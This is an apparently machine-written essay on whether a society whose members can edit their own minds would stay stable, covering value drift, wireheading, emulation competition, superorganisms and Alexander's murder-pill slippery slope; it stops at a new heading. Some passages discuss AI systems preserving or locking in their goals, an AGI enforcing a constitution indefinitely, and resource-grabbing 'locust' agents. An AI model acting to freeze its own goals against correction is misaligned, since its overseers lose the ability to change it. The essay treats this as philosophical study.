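# Would a society whose members can rewrite their own minds be stable, and how could it be governed?

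## What it means to modify one's own mind, and what stability means

Self-modification is a deliberate change by an agent, human or machine, to its own abilities, moods, beliefs or values. People have always done some of this, slowly and imprecisely. They practise, pray, drink, see therapists, or move to another city in the hope of becoming a different sort of person. Philosophers and others who write about the far future have asked what would happen if anyone could do it quickly and exactly. Contracts and elections depend on people who sign or vote on Monday wanting roughly the same things on Friday. If that were no longer true, it is unclear which familiar institutions would still work, or whether people would still care about anything that people today would recognise as worth having.

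### Five edits to one mind

Suppose a translator named Ruth has lost her brother, and she owns a device that alters her mind one part at a time. She can lift her mood so that the grief stops. She can delete the memory of his last week in hospital. She can give herself fluent Finnish and take on better-paid work. She can make herself believe the doctors did everything possible, whatever the records show. Or she can change her values so that she stops caring about her brother.

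Ruth can check the mood edit and the Finnish fairly easily because she made them for a purpose. If her Finnish is poor, or her new calm leaves her unable to write to his children, she can see that the edit failed and reverse it. Edits to memory and belief are harder to check because they remove the evidence she would use. But she still wants the truth, so a note in her own handwriting would give her a reason to look again, unless she has also made the new belief immovable. The value edit differs from all of these because it changes the standard by which she judges the edit. Once Ruth no longer cares about her brother, she learns from the note only that her earlier self wanted something she does not. The edit was a disaster by her old standard and a relief by her new one, and she has no other standard of her own for deciding between them.

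Real edits would not sort so neatly. A strong enough mood edit may also change values. A parent who feels no fear for her children, for example, may guard them less and, after some years, be less bothered by this. Some value edits also pass both standards. *A World of Views* (2014), a paper on post-human societies, describes people who hold reason to be the highest value and alter their brains to express it more. They would approve of the edit both before and after making it.

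Changes are worrying when only the later person approves of them. Value drift is gradual change in what an agent or a population cares about, in a direction it would not have approved beforehand. People may accept in small steps a change they would refuse all at once. Ruth would refuse to stop loving her brother tonight, but she might well accept a small reduction each spring in how much the anniversary hurts, and each year she would be slightly more detached when judging the next reduction.

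### Which of the means exist

Habit, drugs and brain stimulation can already change a mind, but none of them can change a single belief or value and leave the rest of the mind alone. In a 2009 interview with Oxford Alumni Magazine, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was sceptical about the smart drugs of the time. He thought coffee, Ritalin and modafinil gave some people a short-term benefit, mainly more mental energy and easier concentration, and he expected the memory drugs then in development to involve some trade-off. Brain stimulation, used as a medical treatment, has sometimes altered patients' feelings or character.

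Such precise editing is conjecture. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom describes what it would require. A machine would have to read the state of a person's synapses, the junctions between nerve cells, of which there are perhaps trillions, and interpret what they encode. It would then have to work out which changes would add the new knowledge without spoiling what was already there or shifting the personality too far, and make those changes physically. Bostrom thinks this would take mature superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Until then, he thinks, reading, thinking, talking and meditating are the best ways to gain fine control over one's own brain.

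Much of the literature avoids the difficulty of editing living tissue by imagining an emulation (also called an upload), a software copy of a human brain that someone could run, copy and edit. Nobody has made one. A technician could read and rewrite an emulation as a file, but would still have to interpret it, since a list of every synapse does not show which ones hold Ruth's feeling for her brother. Emulation would help with this because the technician could copy Ruth, edit the copy and talk to it before changing the original. It is far from obvious, though, what anyone would owe to the copies that went wrong.

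### Autopotency and the plastic world

*Deep Utopia* (Bostrom, 2024) gives the fullest picture of a society with such powers. Bostrom supposes that humanity has built superintelligence safely and reached "technological maturity", when control over nature is close to the maximum possible. Human nature then becomes "fully malleable". He calls the individual's share in this power autopotency, which *New Book Summary*, a newsletter digest of the book, explains as the ability to modify ourselves and our own internal states.

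The plastic world is the last of five stages of utopia. Smith, in *Nick Bostrom's Deep Utopia*, lists the four before it: a society with better government and culture, one with plentiful resources, one in which nobody has to work, and a "post-instrumental" one in which human effort serves no practical purpose. At that fourth stage, even private effort loses its point. Hammerton (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, a review that shares the book's title, gives the examples of tiny robots that condition the body during sleep, making exercise unnecessary, and AI-directed brain editing that installs knowledge without study. In a plastic utopia, people can configure anything as they like, including their physical form and mental state, according to Cuthbertson in *AI and the meaning of life*. Arena Magazine's *The Prophet of Doom Gets Positive* adds desires, which matter most here.

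Bostrom distinguishes a "solved" world from a "plastic" one in Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024). Autopotency can also exist without abundance. An emulation might be able to rewrite every desire it has and still be too poor to pay for the computer it runs on. Any society whose members have autopotency faces the problem of stability, whether it is rich or poor, and much of the pessimism in the literature concerns poor ones.

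Even at technological maturity, some wishes would go unmet. Bostrom gives the example of two billionaires who each want to own the longest yacht in the world. They want a positional good, which is a good whose worth depends on having more of it than other people. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* (2025), a blog essay responding to Bostrom's book, accepts that he discusses such limits but argues that he underplays both positional goods and control over other people. If Ruth wants her sister's forgiveness, she can't produce it by changing her own brain, but she can delete the wish. An autopotent person can always close the gap between what she wants and what she has by changing what she wants, and this will often be easier than changing the world. Several of the fears discussed below arise from this.

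*Deep Utopia* is mainly about what would give life meaning in such a world, and Bostrom does not try to show that the world would be stable. He told Clearer Thinking that the book "brackets" the problems of governing and controlling AI so that he could ask what comes afterwards. Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* remarks that he barely touches on politics. The omission is deliberate, and reasonable in a book about purpose, but it leaves unanswered who would stop whom from making which changes to their own mind.

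### Three things that might last

Calling such a society stable could mean that its institutions last, such as its courts, property rules and way of choosing rulers. It could also mean that its members keep their values, or that what is valuable lasts, such as consciousness, friendship and curiosity, though people disagree about what belongs on that list. A society can be stable in any one of these senses without being stable in the other two.

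A society's institutions could survive even if its members' minds changed completely. *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, describes how an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could enforce a constitution indefinitely. Its makers would give it the constitution as its goal, store copies of the AGI in many places, and periodically reload the original to check that later versions still followed the constitution. The courts would then sit on schedule forever, but the citizens might edit themselves, a little in each generation, into beings who want only to file lawsuits and feel nothing while doing so.

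Values could also survive when a society's institutions and culture do not. If the members of two sects made their faith unshakeable, they might fight over a holy city until neither sect had a government, schools or songs left. The survivors would still believe exactly what they believed at the start.

History offers a near example of what is valuable surviving while institutions and values change. Hardly any government of the year 1000 still exists, and opinion on slavery and heresy has since reversed, yet people still have music and friendship. Lasting values should not be treated as good in themselves, since a society that had fixed its values in the year 1000 would have fixed its approval of slavery. So showing that contracts would still bind does not answer the fear that no conscious beings will be left.

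### Four fears and five positions

One fear is coordination failure, in which each member does what is sensible for her alone and together they produce a result nobody wanted. Suppose a rival translator edits out her need for weekends and takes Ruth's clients. Ruth must make the same edit or leave the trade. Once every translator has made it, they all work through their weekends and compete on the same terms as before.

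This fear usually rests on a claim about selection, the growth in share of types that gain resources or copy themselves faster, whether or not anyone intends it. *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* says selection requires only that rates of reproduction differ and that heritable traits influence them. Emulations that copy themselves would meet both conditions, and the effect could be fast. If one emulation in a population of a million doubles its numbers every year while the others stay as they are, its descendants equal all the rest after twenty years and outnumber them by about a million to one after forty. Settling space would not relieve the pressure for long, because the volume within reach grows at most with the cube of time and so falls behind any population that keeps doubling. Members with no interest in reproduction would still have to compete with the growing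 lineage for resources. The essay allows that the competition need not be hostile, since evolution often rewards cooperation and might even favour benevolence or good taste.

If its members wanted to avoid such a race, something would have to forbid or contain it. The usual candidate is what Bostrom calls a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. This could be a world government, a dominant AI, or a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement. The blog essay suggests, only as a guess, that a future without reproductive competition would be unstable, because a single fast-copying lineage would be enough to restart the competition.

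A person's values can drift without competition from anyone else. Ruth's yearly reductions in grief would weaken her attachment to her brother even if she were the last person alive. A population's values can also drift while each member's values stay constant, if people with one set of values leave more copies of themselves than people with another.

The next fear is collapse through wireheading, which means producing reward or pleasure directly in one's own mind instead of through the things that used to cause it. Bostrom writes of people turning into "pleasure blobs", but he thinks the prospect deserves more respect than it gets. He told Clearer Thinking that raw pleasure might turn out to be the most important single good in utopia. Many people would still resist, according to Astral Codex Ten, because a wireheader could produce the feeling of a meaningful life as easily as bliss, and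 that would seem like cheating. Menezes (2016) goes much further in *Non-Evolutionary Superintelligences Do Nothing, Eventually*, arguing that any sufficiently advanced AI free of evolutionary pressure will simplify its own utility function, the measure by which it scores outcomes, until it has nothing left to do. He moves too quickly from what such a mind could do to what it would do. If it uses its current goals to decide whether to rewrite them, it will usually see the rewrite as a loss.

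That reply raises the last fear, that minds could freeze permanently. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft paper that applies decision theory to the question, finds that even an agent with randomly selected desires has some bias towards preserving them. With exact control over its own mind, an agent could make those desires permanent. Forethought calls this power "strong self-modification" and imagines a zealot who chooses certainty in his religion, or an extremist who chooses irrevocable loyalty to a party. The result would be lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely, for instance because values can no longer change. Forethought's essay lists self-modification as one of six routes to such lasting effects, alongside AGI-enforced institutions, concentrated power, space settlement, immortality and the design of new beings. It does not claim high confidence that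 these things will happen, but argues that they are likely enough to justify work on them now. A reader objects in a comment that natural selection may continue among several immortal powers that have fixed on conflicting values.

Conditions that make one of these fears more likely to come true can make another less likely. Where selection is strong, wireheaders who neglect to copy themselves will lose ground to those who do copy themselves, so collapse is mainly a danger for societies sheltered from competition. A singleton that provided this shelter would also be well placed to freeze everyone's values.

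These arguments lead to five positions, and one person can hold more than one of them because some are predictions and others are proposals. Some writers expect competition to strip away whatever in a mind does not help its owner win, including most of what makes life worth living. Others think that even without rivals, people would freely make choices that let their values drift or left them absorbed in pleasure. A third group expects people to see that danger and protect their values so thoroughly that society could never again correct a mistake. Defenders of freedom want a right to change one's own mind under ordinary law, in the spirit of the sociologist James Hughes, who said on the FUTURES Podcast episode *Moral Enhancement Technologies w/ James Hughes* that people with full control of their brains would want to try out different personalities and find "the ones that work best for us".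 Their opponents think ordinary law would not be enough, and that such a society would have to forbid some changes to the mind or require others.

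## The case that competition would destroy what people value

If one translator edits out her need for weekends, her rivals have to make the same edit or leave the trade. Losing weekends is a small loss, but the next edit might remove friendship or humour, or even consciousness if an unconscious translator were cheaper to run. Bostrom's *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) describes how a long series of such changes could leave a rich and busy world that contains nothing people today care about.

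Bostrom argues against what he calls the Panglossian view, that evolution will go on producing good things because it has already produced language, reason and ever more complex societies. He answers that this record may owe a great deal to luck. If life died out on 99.9 percent of planets before anyone there could think about its origins, everyone able to look back would still see a long run of success. Even if the progress so far was inevitable, it need not continue. He sees no strong reason to think either that bad courses are the default or that they aren't, and he wants his readers to be agnostic.

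### The mindless outsourcers and the all-work world

In Bostrom's first scenario, emulations begin by making many copies of themselves. Engineers then learn to isolate parts of an emulated mind, such as the part that does arithmetic, and connect them with parts of other minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners and so earn more, which spreads the standard. An emulation with accounts to do can buy an hour on someone else's arithmetic module instead of knowing arithmetic itself. Later it buys language in the same way. Eventually it lets an "executive module" run its life by scanning its goals and managing its assets. Some emulations still do these things themselves, much as some people knit their own cardigans, but they are less efficient and gradually lose ground.

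Competition might leave vast colonies of modules that are very clever and productive but contain no one who feels anything. Bostrom compares them to corporations and states, which are complex and often effective, though few people think a corporation has experiences beyond those of its staff. He calls the result, in a sense, an uninhabited society. He would consider it a catastrophe if none of the machines were conscious, though he doesn't object to minds made of silicon.

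This depends on whether mental modules work well only when tailored to one another, which nobody knows. If an arithmetic module has to be tailored to a particular language module, and both to a particular executive module, then the most efficient unit might be roughly the size of a human mind. Bostrom allows for this possibility but sees no compelling reason to be confident of it, since human-type minds may be the best design only for creatures limited to neurons.

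In the second scenario the workers stay conscious but lose everything they used to do for its own sake, which for Bostrom includes humour, love, games, dancing, philosophy, food, friendship and parenting. A taste for these things helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. But in a different economy the fittest type might work nonstop on "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure".

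Nothing like this seems to be happening now, and Bostrom thinks this is because people's desires don't match their present opportunities to reproduce. A man who wanted as many descendants as possible would donate to every sperm bank that accepted him, but hardly anyone does this. Average incomes have risen because the economy has grown faster than the population, which has grown slowly because most people want few children and children take about fifteen years to mature. The Hutterites, an Anabaptist sect that opposes birth control, are an exception, with an average of nine children per woman. Emulations would remove the biological delay, since a copy is an adult at once, and their numbers could double in days. If they copied freely, average income would fall towards subsistence. A welfare programme that guaranteed every copy a minimum income would quickly go bankrupt, however fast the economy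 grew.

Art and play might survive as displays, as the peacock's tail has. The tail advertises health because only a healthy bird can grow one. Bostrom is doubtful, partly because much display in nature serves sexual selection and emulations would reproduce by copying. They might also have better ways to prove their worth. Lenders judge wealth by bank statements rather than expensive watches, and if an auditor could inspect a mind directly, poetry would be an inefficient way to show intelligence. Some displays are also worthless in themselves. At the potlatch ceremonies of the Kwakiutl, in the American Northwest, rival chiefs competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

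### How a small advantage becomes a majority

Suppose a type that never takes holidays makes up 1 percent of a population and grows 1 percent faster in each generation than everyone else. The ratio of this type to the rest starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of about e^0.01 each generation. The two groups are therefore equal after t generations, where e^(0.01t) = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / 0.01, or about 460. After 230 generations, the type is still only about 9 percent of the population. Another 460 generations after reaching half, it is 99 percent.

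If a generation lasts 25 years, the type takes about 11,500 years to reach half, roughly the time since people began to farm. Laws, tastes and technology would change so often in that time that a steady 1 percent advantage is implausible. If a generation lasts a day, the same 460 generations take about fifteen months, and a parliament might not have finished its hearings on the matter by then. Keeping the type rare at the start would not help much, because even from one in a million it would reach half in about 1,380 generations, or less than four years at one generation a day. The size of the advantage matters more. At 10 percent per generation, with daily generations, the type goes from 1 percent to half in about 48 days.

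A society could try to avoid all this by persuading everyone to stop copying, but *Evolutionary Considerations Against a Plastic Utopia* supposes that a single fast-copying lineage could restart the race. To start such a lineage, one system needs only to copy itself, bind its descendants to a stable design and have them reproduce faster than they die. The resulting shortage of land and energy would be worst near the crowded place where the lineage started. The essay suggests that today's falling birth rates in wealthy countries may be temporary. It also identifies a benefit of the competition, since people who had to struggle for resources would not live like bored, spoiled children with nothing important to do.

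The arithmetic takes the advantage as given. For competition to destroy what people value, several other things have to be true:

- The winning trait has to pass reliably from each copy to the next, and it has to remain an advantage when it is common.
- The things people value have to cost something, so that a rival gains by dropping them.
- Numbers have to grow faster than resources, or small savings will not decide who survives.
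- Nobody can be in a position to stop the process, whether by law, agreement or force.

### Why bans and markets might not be enough

Bostrom calls an agent eudaemonic if it keeps consciousness and activities valued for their own sake, and he points out that such agents could be outcompeted in two senses. They could lose their resources to more efficient rivals and die out, or they could live on forever in the same numbers and comfort but become a shrinking share of the population as everyone else multiplied. If a million eudaemonic agents start as half the population and the others grow to a trillion, the eudaemonic agents become about one in a million.

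Bostrom considers the second outcome a disaster too, because the others would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have supported more meaningful lives. People will disagree about this more than about extinction. Someone who mainly cares that existing people and their descendants live well could conclude that things had gone fine, because that million would still have their dances and dinners. The worry about shares is strongest for someone who thinks a large good future is much better than a small one.

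To forbid the dangerous types, the authorities might have to ban experiment and enhancement altogether and allow no social reorganisation. Bostrom rejects such a "fossilized" world as undesirable in itself. He thinks random copying errors would be easy to prevent, since an emulation could check a copy against the original several times before running it. But new types can also come from unexpected combinations of modules, added abilities, growing up, or hearing a persuasive idea, and in a society of people who rewrite their own minds, this would happen all the time.

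A ban on creating new types would also come too late, because some people alive today would copy themselves many times if they could, and would give up leisure to do it. Bostrom sees no practical and ethical way of removing them from the population. He would still allow narrow bans in a supporting role, such as a law against building powerful AI with goals hostile to human values. But his argument is about controlling who exists, and a law could instead limit how often anyone makes copies. His own proposal also targets behavior, using taxes and subsidies under a singleton to change which activities are profitable.

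Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that the market would make such measures unnecessary. People who value dancing will pay to dance, and nobody today thinks the state must tax investment to make sure that people consume enough. An emulation could likewise outsource its arithmetic and spend the savings on music. But first, property rights may fail, because a type that becomes immensely powerful can take what it wants in a coup, or more quietly by influencing legislation, and nobody yet owns the resources of space. Second, values may not last, because some eudaemonic agents will change or have offspring who differ from them, and an equal number would have to change in the other direction to make up for it. Third, the survival of eudaemonic life into the far future is a public good, so everyone who cares about it benefits whether or not they paid for it. A million people might all want it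 and still not contribute, because each notices that her own contribution makes no difference.

The public-good argument applies only to Ruth's wish that there should be dancers in ten thousand years. Her own dancing is not a public good, and she has every reason to pay for it herself. The point about changing values is more serious where self-modification is free. If one eudaemonic agent in a thousand edits away the love of idleness each year and nobody ever edits it back, half of them will have lost it after about 690 years, even if the courts are perfect and eudaemonic agents grow as fast as the others.

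One country couldn't simply protect its own way of life, either. Bostrom argues that selection would reappear between countries, since those that taxed efficient types to support dancers would grow more slowly than those that didn't. Governments that foresaw this might drop the policy long before another country overtook them.

### Emulations that accept deletion

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes the kind of competitor that might win an unregulated market. A superorganism is a group of related emulations who will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Most of its advantage comes from its members' willingness to be deleted, since an emulation that cared about its own survival would rather escape. Human workers produce much less when they are tired, bored or distracted. A superorganism could save a worker's state at its best, run a fresh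 copy for each short job and delete the copy when the job was done. Shulman thinks this might multiply output severalfold for tasks that take less than about an hour.

The gains from training could be larger still. A superorganism could teach a million copies by different methods, use the best few as templates for the next generation and delete the rest. It could also alter the software in ways that imitate drugs, surgery or genetic changes. Most of these alterations would leave a copy impaired or mentally ill, so only a group that could delete its failures could try many of them. Deleting copies after a limited time would also stop their values from drifting apart.

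Shulman thinks the required attitude already exists. In a survey of philosophers, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives a teletransporter, a machine that destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. People with such views might regard being deleted and restarted from yesterday's save as no worse than forgetting a night of heavy drinking. Others might accept deletion as a soldier accepts death for her country. Even a founder who cared only about her own future copies would have a reason to make them loyal. If she cared about two of them equally, she would likely get more of what she wants if they cared equally about each other.

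People would keep copying emulations as long as each one earned more than its computer cost to rent, and in a perfectly competitive market this would drive wages down to the rent. A lineage with even a modest advantage could then outbid the others for hardware, and those that lived on their wages could no longer afford to run. Some alterations to a mind will raise its output but also its risk of insanity or changed values. Shulman argues that when wages are near subsistence, competition could force almost everyone to adopt them.

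He also explains how a country that banned all this could lose to a rival that allowed it. Its economy would grow more slowly, and with economies doubling perhaps every few weeks, the gap would soon be enormous. The country would also be at a disadvantage in war. Suppose either side could destroy the other with a first strike, but the retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's inhabitants. Self-concerned citizens would each face a 90 percent chance of death, but a superorganism could replace its dead with new copies as it built new hardware, and would treat the loss much like an ordinary day's deletions.

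Robin Hanson, an economist who has written at length about emulations, disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observes that species and human organisations achieve close loyalty on a small scale, as in a brain or a team, but much less in a nation. Values are hard to keep aligned when the parts of a large system adapt to different local conditions. If a lineage keeps returning to one saved mind, it loses much of what its copies have learned in different jobs, and there may be no easy way to merge the copies. Hanson thinks that property rights, contracts and trade would bring most of the gains with fewer resources. For example, an emulation could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for it.

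Hanson makes a good case that superorganisms would stay fairly small. But he disputes only how much loyalty the winners would need, and his contracts would do little to reassure anyone who fears losing leisure and friendship. In his alternative, emulations still die when they cannot pay, and efficient users of resources still displace the others, as he says has often happened among farmers.

### Races for position

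People can also be drawn into a race without any copying, because they want the same job. In *Enhancement and Obsolescence*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (2015) argues that continuous improvement in human enhancement could do more harm than good, because each cohort of enhanced people would risk losing important social goods to the next, better-enhanced cohort. He calls this an "enhanced rat race" and raises the possibility of people becoming obsolete by their early twenties. In *Yesterday's child*, Sparrow (2019) applies the argument to gene editing. If the edits available to parents get better every year, those chosen for a child born this year will soon be out of date.

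Slides by Sparrow (2022) summarize the argument as "one shot" enhancement plus rapid progress leading to obsolescence. People who can freely modify themselves aren't limited to one enhancement. Ruth can buy this year's memory edit at fifty just as a new graduate can at twenty, so she need not become obsolete, but she has to keep buying edits. If twenty translators compete for one post and all of them buy the edit, each still has one chance in twenty, but all of them have less money.

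*Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative* objects that Sparrow relies on speculation about rapid progress in gene editing, which he himself declines to call likely. Zuk, Kostick and Lázaro-Muñoz (2019), in *Could Genetic Enhancement Really Lead to Obsolescence?*, point out that part of the harm he describes is psychosocial, arising from how other people would view the children. Danaher, in *Embracing Human Obsolescence*, agrees that rapid obsolescence is a problem but notes that Sparrow admits it does not settle the case against enhancement.

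Allen Buchanan, as well as Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, reply more broadly to worries about position that many enhancements also benefit other people. If all twenty translators remember more, one of them still gets the post, but readers get better translations from all of them. A pure race for position is wasteful, since it leaves everyone where they started but with less money, but it needn't remove anything people value. Competition is dangerous when the edit that helps someone get ahead also removes something people value, as in the example of lost weekends.

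### Losses that everyone would avoid

Every translator would welcome a rule against editing out weekends, because they have all lost their weekends without gaining any clients. In his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls such cases negative-sum dynamics, where competition leaves all parties worse off than some available alternative. His examples are arms races and a race to colonise space in which everyone uses up resources to go faster. The remedy is coordination, which may be hard to achieve, but nobody wants it to fail, and better technology might make it easier.

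Carlsmith thinks people too often confuse this problem with a harder one, the failure of the strategy-stealing assumption. This assumption, named by Paul Christiano, is that agents with good values can copy any competitive strategy and so suffer no inherent disadvantage. For example, a utilitarian competing with a machine that wants only to make paperclips can gather resources exactly as the machine does, and the two need differ only in how they finally use them.

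Carlsmith explains why this might work by separating labour from the values that direct it and from the things valued. A parent can hire a security guard to protect a child, so the parent doesn't have to be strong and the child doesn't have to be useful. The same distinction considerably weakens Bostrom's first scenario. If unconscious modules do all the work while conscious owners direct it and spend the proceeds, the world still has conscious inhabitants. The danger returns when the owners also give up directing the work, as Bostrom's emulations do when they hire an executive module.

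The assumption fails most clearly for what Carlsmith calls locusts, agents that value growing and consuming resources as fast as possible for its own sake. Suppose that burning a galaxy lets you reach the next one 1 percent faster. A paperclip maker wants the galaxy for paperclips, so it would sign a treaty against burning galaxies. A locust would gain nothing from the treaty, because burning galaxies is what it wants. The remaining option is to stop locusts from arising or growing powerful, and Carlsmith finds the degree of control this might take frightening.

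Agents with good values may also be at a disadvantage for less exotic reasons. They may refuse to lie or steal, or may have to protect fragile biological bodies. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny that they could not accept. They may lose time reflecting on what they are doing, or spend resources on preventing value drift while their rivals don't. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail*, a short comment on Christiano's idea, adds that some goals are easier to pursue in groups. It is easier to build AI systems and institutions for a goal when the results can be checked, and easier to coordinate around a simple goal. For example, it is much easier to count copies than to tell whether an institution has produced more friendship.

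Carlsmith admits that his example is a bit of a cheat, because it picks, out of all possible values, the ones best placed to beat yours, and real competition might never produce them. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. And he thinks a world of locusts might be less empty than it sounds. The locusts would probably have to be intelligent to build spaceships and outwit each other, and if any mind that can model itself is conscious, they would be conscious too. He is less hopeful about beauty or kindness to the weak. He concludes that the best futures would probably require considerable restraint on competition, at least where locust-like values are concerned, despite the risks.

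### Patience and defence

Most of these disadvantages would disappear if good agents were patient enough. Ruth could edit out her love of weekends, work exactly as her rival does for forty years, and then restore that love and retire rich. Rival lineages might do the same over much longer periods, and the patient ones' values would be intact when they stopped competing.

The plan has two weak points. Ruth's intention to restore herself must survive every edit she makes in the meantime, and checking that it has survived takes effort. If the checks reduce a careful lineage's growth by 1 percent per generation, a careless lineage that starts at 1 percent of the population reaches half in the same 460 generations as before. The careless lineage's values would drift in different directions along the way because it did nothing to preserve them, so its members need not all turn into locusts, but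 few would have any reason to bring back weekends.

The other weak point is that patient people have to stop competing eventually. If their rivals never stop, Ruth will start to fall behind on the day she restores her weekends, so she may keep postponing it. She can retire safely only if she will be able to keep what she has gathered.

This is why it matters whether defence is easier than attack. A reader who commented on Carlsmith's talk thinks there is perhaps an 80 percent chance that defenders will have the advantage in space, and concludes that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 percent of the future's expected value. Carlsmith is wary of people who are confident about how wars in space would go. The same reader mentions two dangers that strong defences at home would not remove. Someone with very few resources might be able to trigger vacuum decay, a hypothetical physical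 process that would destroy everything it reached, and a rush to launch space probes would favour whoever spent the least time thinking before launching.

Strong defences would therefore protect what people already own and keep eudaemonic agents from dying out. They would do much less to preserve those agents' share of total resources, since unclaimed space would still go to whoever arrived first. Bostrom doubts that the less efficient side must lose a war even without strong defences. The two kinds of agent would probably not form opposing sides, and some eudaemonic agents might join the winning alliance. Their safety would be guaranteed if the alliance's members could make verifiable commitments.

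### Cooperation and variety

In a keynote in San Diego in December 2025, the AI researcher Beren Millidge denied that fierce competition reduces everything to one ruthless type. His example was plankton, which compete intensely in water that is much the same everywhere. A great many kinds exist, rather than a single super-plankton that has replaced all the others. An organism with a limited energy budget cannot be good at everything, so it specialises, and each new species creates openings for others. When one type becomes common, other types also gain by specialising in countering it, which biologists call frequency-dependent selection.

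If Millidge is right, the growth calculation's most important assumption, that a type's advantage stays constant as it spreads, is false. A type whose 1 percent advantage shrinks as it spreads, and vanishes when it makes up a fifth of the population, will stay at about a fifth indefinitely.

Millidge makes a similar argument about values. He says affection and friendship came out of harsh competition because groups that cooperate beat individuals who don't. Play and curiosity lead a learner to try new things, and anger and envy move people to punish cheats. Bostrom already grants that such dispositions were useful to our ancestors, and asks whether they will remain useful. That depends largely on whether Millidge's conditions hold. The agents need roughly equal power, gains from working together, and repeated dealings with partners who remember. They also need limited computing power, so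 that they do better by following a rule such as "do not steal" than by calculating each time whether they would get away with it.

Millidge lists several ways in which a world of many AIs might fail to meet these conditions. One agent might become far stronger than the rest. Agents might merge, or read each other's minds so well that nobody could cheat, which would make the feelings that guard against cheating useless. A ruler who could send a copy of itself in place of a general would not have to fear disloyalty, so minds might grow very large, perhaps until only one was left. Such a mind would be close to Shulman's superorganism, although Millidge expects members to join because its values appeal to them.

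People who could edit themselves might fail the conditions in much the same way. Ruth's anger at a client who cheats her is useful while she has to enforce her own agreements. Once a cheap service can inspect both parties' intentions, the anger only distracts her from her work, and a rival who deletes their own anger will translate a little faster.

One reader of the keynote argued that people's habit of cooperating even when it doesn't benefit them leaves them open to exploitation, and would collapse once selfish, fast-copying rivals appeared. Another accepted that machines might develop trust, reputation and something like affection, but saw no reason to expect them to extend these to humans or to feel anything. This reader wrote that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, but a world with only corporations in it would be dead. Millidge's argument gives some reason to expect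 that behaviour resembling friendship would survive competition. It might survive without anyone there to enjoy it, though, if the behaviour is possible, or at least more efficient, without the feeling, and nobody knows enough about consciousness to say whether it is.

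## The case that people would drift or collapse through their own choices

Even if Ruth had no rivals to undercut her, nobody made copies of themselves, and the courts protected what she owned, she could still become someone she would once have hated to be. It might happen by small steps, by accident, through pleasure, or because she chose a change she had no way to judge.

### Gandhi and the pills

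In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, Alexander (2012) imagines that someone offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer. Gandhi refuses because he is still a pacifist and knows that people would die. The same person then offers him $1 million to take a pill that would make him only 1 percent less reluctant to murder. Gandhi still wouldn't hurt anyone after taking it, and he could save lives by giving the money to charity, so he accepts the offer, which the person then repeats.

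Alexander supposes that Gandhi is always comfortable with becoming 5 percent more murderous than he currently is, but no more. Gandhi therefore plans to stop after five pills. But when he decides about the sixth, he has only 95 percent of his original reluctance to murder, and he is comfortable with 90. At 90 he is comfortable with 85, and so on until he has taken a hundred pills and has $100 million and no reluctance left.

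Invented prices show how this could happen without a mistake at any step. Suppose the original Gandhi prices the harm from taking k pills at $0.1 million times k squared. The fifth pill then adds $0.9 million of harm and the sixth adds $1.1 million. He is paid $1 million per pill, so he wants exactly five. After taking five, he uses the same formula but counts from where he is now, so he prices the harm from the sixth pill at only $0.1 million and takes it too.

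| Pill | Payment | Harm as the original Gandhi prices it | Harm as the man taking it prices it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | $1 million | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| 5th | $1 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| 6th | $1 million | $1.1 million | $0.1 million |
| 11th | $1 million | $2.1 million | $0.1 million |
| 100th | $1 million | $19.9 million | $0.9 million |

Each run of five pills looks like a gain of $2.5 million to Gandhi as he is when he starts it, but the original Gandhi would say the whole series does $1 billion of harm in return for $100 million in payments.

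The slide continues only if Gandhi starts treating each new level of pacifism as normal, because a weaker aversion alone would not keep him taking pills. Suppose the pills weaken his aversion but he still measures from the pacifism he started with. After five pills he feels the harm 95 percent as strongly, so he values the harm of the sixth at 0.95 × $1.1 million, or about $1.05 million, and turns it down. Alexander's example of a computer game works in much the same way. He means to stop playing at midnight, but at midnight ten more minutes of play seem worth more than ten minutes of sleep, and at 12:10 they seem so again.

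His remedy is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary limit that a person commits to defending. Gandhi could swear to take only five pills. If he didn't trust his oath, he could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took a sixth. This stops him as long as he values the possessions more than the next payments. Once at 95 percent, Gandhi would want a new fence at 90, so the friend must refuse to renegotiate.

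The friend's threat is weaker where people can edit any part of their own minds, because Gandhi could first delete his attachment to the possessions and then take the sixth pill with nothing to lose. It would be safer for the friend to hold the pills or have the power to reverse the change. People call this kind of agreement, which binds one's future self, a Ulysses pact. Alexander thinks a fence at midnight is easier to defend than one at 12:10 because midnight is a round number. By the same reasoning, "no pills" is easier to defend than "five pills", although Gandhi would forgo $5 million.

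The main reply to this argument is that agents who understand their situation will protect their goals. A Gandhi who foresaw where the pills led would refuse the first one unless he had a way to hold himself to a limit. But this is much easier for Gandhi because the buyer labels the pills, whereas nobody tells Ruth that this spring's small reduction in grief is the fourth of a hundred steps.

The inducement need not be money, either, because a person with several values can give up part of one for the sake of another. In a comment on erratio's *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (2010), Alicorn discussed a man who values not being deluded and is offered a pill that conflicts with this. Alicorn thought he might still take it if he had a strong enough competing value, such as care for a family whom his depression was harming. Most people would find that decent of him, and such a motive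 could lead him to take a much larger dose than 1 percent.

Whole societies can drift too. Alexander thinks slippery slopes are real wherever a policy changes people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies. If a parliament legalised edits one at a time, many of those voting on the next edit would already have used the previous one.

### Changes nobody intended

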